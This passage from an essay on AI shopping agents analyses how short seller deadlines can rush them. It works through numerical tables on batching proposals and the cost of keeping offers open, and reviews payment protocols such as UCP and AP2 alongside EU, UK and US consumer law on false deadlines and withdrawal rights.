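A marketplace for agents could use the same idea with much longer intervals. It would collect sellers' proposals for, say, a minute after a buyer's request, then show them all together in random order, so that a seller that replied in two seconds would have no advantage over one that took fifty.

Suppose one proposal arrives every 20 seconds, each gives the buyer a surplus between $0 and $18, and delay costs the buyer 5 cents a second.

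| Proposals collected | Time | Best surplus, on average | Cost of delay | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 s | $9.00 | $1.00 | $8.00 |
| 2 | 40 s | $12.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 | 60 s | $13.50 | $3.00 | $10.50 |
| 4 | 80 s | $14.40 | $4.00 | $10.40 |
| 5 | 100 s | $15.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |

A one-minute interval is best here, though any interval from 40 to 100 seconds does nearly as well. With batching, an agent doesn't need the skill of waiting, which agents in Microsoft's simulated market lacked, but it must still compare the proposals for the buyer to gain. An agent that waited a minute and then picked at random would average $6, less than the $8 it would have got by taking the first proposal.

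The marketplace should keep proposals sealed. If sellers could see one another's proposals, they would all wait until the last moment to undercut the lowest by a cent, and the race would move to the end of the interval. The marketplace also has to require proposals to stay valid for a minimum time after the interval ends. Otherwise, a seller could attach a two-second deadline that starts when the buyer first sees the proposal. A seller might also contact the buyer's agent directly and get it to accept a deal before the interval ends. The gastroenterologists' remedy would work there too, if the agent could cancel that deal after seeing the other proposals.

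No published experiment seems to have tried this with language-model agents. Microsoft's market would suit such a test, since the researchers could change only when the proposals appear and keep everything else the same.

### Who pays for an offer that stays open

An offer that must stay open gives the buyer a free option. Suppose a seller offers the machine part at the market price, which is equally likely to rise or fall by $4 over the next hour. A buyer with an hour to answer can accept if the price rises and buy elsewhere if it falls. Half the time it saves $4 at the seller's expense, so the offer costs the seller $2 on average. Sellers can't tell buyers that wait for the price to move from those that only want time to check the part, so they may charge everyone for the option.

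To see whether time to check would still be worth the price, suppose competition leaves the seller an average profit of $30 per offer under any rule. With a 10-second deadline, the seller earns this by charging $80 and selling every time. If the buyer has time to check, the seller makes a sale only seven times in ten, so it has to charge about $93, plus any charge for the option.

The table adds the option's full cost. It assumes that price changes grow with the square root of time, as in standard models of random price movements, and that checking costs the buyer nothing.

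| Offer stays open for | Typical price change | Cost of the option | Seller charges | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, too short to check | – | – | $80.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 minute | $0.52 | $0.26 | $93.23 | $4.74 |
| 1 hour | $4.00 | $2.00 | $95.71 | $3.00 |
| 4 hours | $8.00 | $4.00 | $98.57 | $1.00 |

The buyer is better off after all costs with a minute to check the part than with a lower price and no time to check. The check prevents $3 of waste on bad parts, which is more than the option costs. Beyond about two and a quarter hours, the option costs more than the check saves, and the rule hurts the buyer it is meant to protect. The objection is therefore a weak reason to reject minimum response times, but a good reason to keep them short, especially for goods whose prices change quickly.

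A marketplace can also give buyers time while limiting their option to profit from price changes. It could let the price follow a published index while the buyer checks, which removes that option, or it could let the buyer accept at once and cancel later for a fee. With a $4 fee, the buyer has no reason to cancel just because the market price has fallen by $4, but it will still cancel an $80 part that turns out to be worth $40 to it. Like the return costs considered earlier, the fee applies only to bad parts, so it costs the buyer $1.20 on average. The one-point fee in Niederle and Roth's experiment was similar in that it was always smaller than the gain from moving to a better firm.

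### What the payment standards cover

None of the main standards for agent purchases described here sets a minimum response time. UCP lets the seller set the expiry time, with a default of six hours, and Amazon's developer documentation for its Alexa+ assistant follows the same format and default. Sending an order to a person for approval doesn't pause the countdown. A UCP session can expire from any unfinished state, and the link to the seller's approval page usually expires with it. A seller can therefore require human review and let the offer expire before the person reaches the page.

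The standards do much more to limit what an agent can spend. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page describes the protocol as an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. Under the protocol's *Delegate payment* specification, each payment token is good for one payment, up to a maximum amount, to one seller, in one checkout session, before a set time. A token for the machine part could stop the seller from charging $90, but not from delivering a part that doesn't fit. Under the protocol's *Checkout lifecycle*, an expired session is treated as cancelled and can't be reopened.

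AP2, the companion standard to UCP, records the user's permission in signed *mandates*. When an agent will buy on its own, AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A short expiry limits the damage if someone misuses the mandate, but it also gives the agent a second deadline, set by the user's side rather than the seller's. A seller could slow the agent's checks until the mandate expires, leaving the agent without authority to accept an offer that is still open.

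AP2 also makes it hard to accept several offers and later keep only the best, as graduate students could under an earlier version of the Resolution. An agent that has presented a mandate to one seller must receive a formal rejection before it presents another. The rule prevents an agent from using the same permission twice. But the main specification doesn't say how quickly a seller must reply, so a slow seller might be able to keep the agent from accepting rival offers before they lapse.

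The August 25, 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* could help slow agents by requiring sellers to sign their checkout terms, including any expiry time in them. If a seller signs terms that expire at 12:00 and then signs the same terms again at 12:05, the buyer has evidence that the offer did not really end at 12:00. The signature does not cover deadlines stated only in chat messages, such as "this price ends in ten seconds".

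AP2 also lets developers define new limits for a mandate, provided that ordinary software can check them. Although this isn't an existing feature, a developer could define a limit that forbids any purchase whose terms reached the agent less than 60 seconds earlier or were set to expire within 60 seconds of arriving. This would build default refusal into the payment system, where the seller could see it and the model couldn't override it. The seller would check this limit because it applies to what is being bought, so a dishonest seller might ignore it, but the signed mandate would then be evidence in a dispute.

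### What the law bans

Consumer law is stricter about false deadlines than real ones. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, including falsely telling consumers that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". A regulator doesn't have to show that the claim changed anyone's choice. The UK has the same ban in Schedule 20 of its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

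This ban would probably not apply to the seller of the machine part, because the seller really does withdraw its offer after ten seconds. Depending on the circumstances, the deadline could still be illegal under the broader rules against aggressive selling.

The right to withdraw is more useful against truthful deadlines, because the buyer doesn't have to prove that the seller did anything wrong. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys goods online usually has 14 days after delivery to cancel without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. Since June 19, 2026, a later directive has also required sellers to provide an online withdrawal function, such as a button. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 give a similar 14-day right.

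This right makes acceptance revocable on a very large scale, and the law deals with the free-option problem through exceptions. Consumers can't withdraw from purchases of goods that spoil quickly, goods made to order, goods whose price depends on movements in financial markets outside the seller's control, or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. In most of these cases, a cancellation could leave the seller with something it can no longer sell at the same price. The exceptions also cover many purchases with real deadlines, so the right is missing in some of the situations where an agent is most likely to be hurried.

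In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which can include a false deadline that misleads buyers about something important. Federal law gives buyers no general right to cancel an online purchase. The Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their homes or at temporary locations, but it excludes sales made entirely online.

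| Buyer | False deadline | Truthful but very short deadline | Cancelling an online purchase of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer in the EU or UK | Specifically banned | No specific ban | Usually 14 days, with exceptions |
| Consumer in the US | Can be illegal deception | No specific ban | No general federal right |
| Company in the EU or UK | Can be illegal as misleading advertising | No specific ban | No general right |
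| Company in the US | Can be illegal deception or fraud | No specific ban | No general right |

### When the buyer is an agent

EU and UK consumer law protects individuals who buy for purposes outside their work. A company that buys through an AI agent therefore does not get the 14-day right to cancel, even if a seller can easily rush the agent. The company has to rely on the contract, rules against misleading advertising to businesses, and general fraud law.

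A consumer who shops through an agent is still a consumer, so the right to withdraw should still apply. The agent could finish checking the product after buying it and cancel within the 14 days if the product is wrong. Few people do this for small purchases, but an agent could do it every time. Sellers might respond by raising prices or offering less generous return terms.

The ban on false deadlines is harder to apply. It refers to depriving *consumers* of the time to make an informed choice. If only software reads the countdown, a seller could argue that it deceived no consumer. A regulator could answer that the agent was making the consumer's choice and the consumer bore the loss. The regulator's reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the 2005 directive was written for human shoppers and doesn't settle the point.

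American law is clearer that a hasty acceptance can bind the principal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act lets an individual avoid the effect of some mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct them. But this covers the individual's own mistakes, so it doesn't obviously help someone whose agent accepted too quickly.

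An older American rule, section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, may help companies. A merchant that promises in a signed record to hold an offer for goods open can't withdraw it early just because the buyer paid nothing for the promise. The protection lasts for the time stated, up to three months. A signed checkout with an expiry time might count as such a promise, though a court could decide that the expiry time only shows when the session ends. Even if it counts, the rule would hold the seller only to the time it chose, which could be as short as ten seconds.

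The EU may update its rules through the Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address manipulative design and other online practices. The act was not in force in December 2026. The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it can become law. The act would close the gap in the existing ban if it stated that a false statement to a consumer's agent counts as one to the consumer. Protecting agents from truthful ten-second deadlines would require a minimum response time, which most marketplaces could introduce sooner through their own terms.
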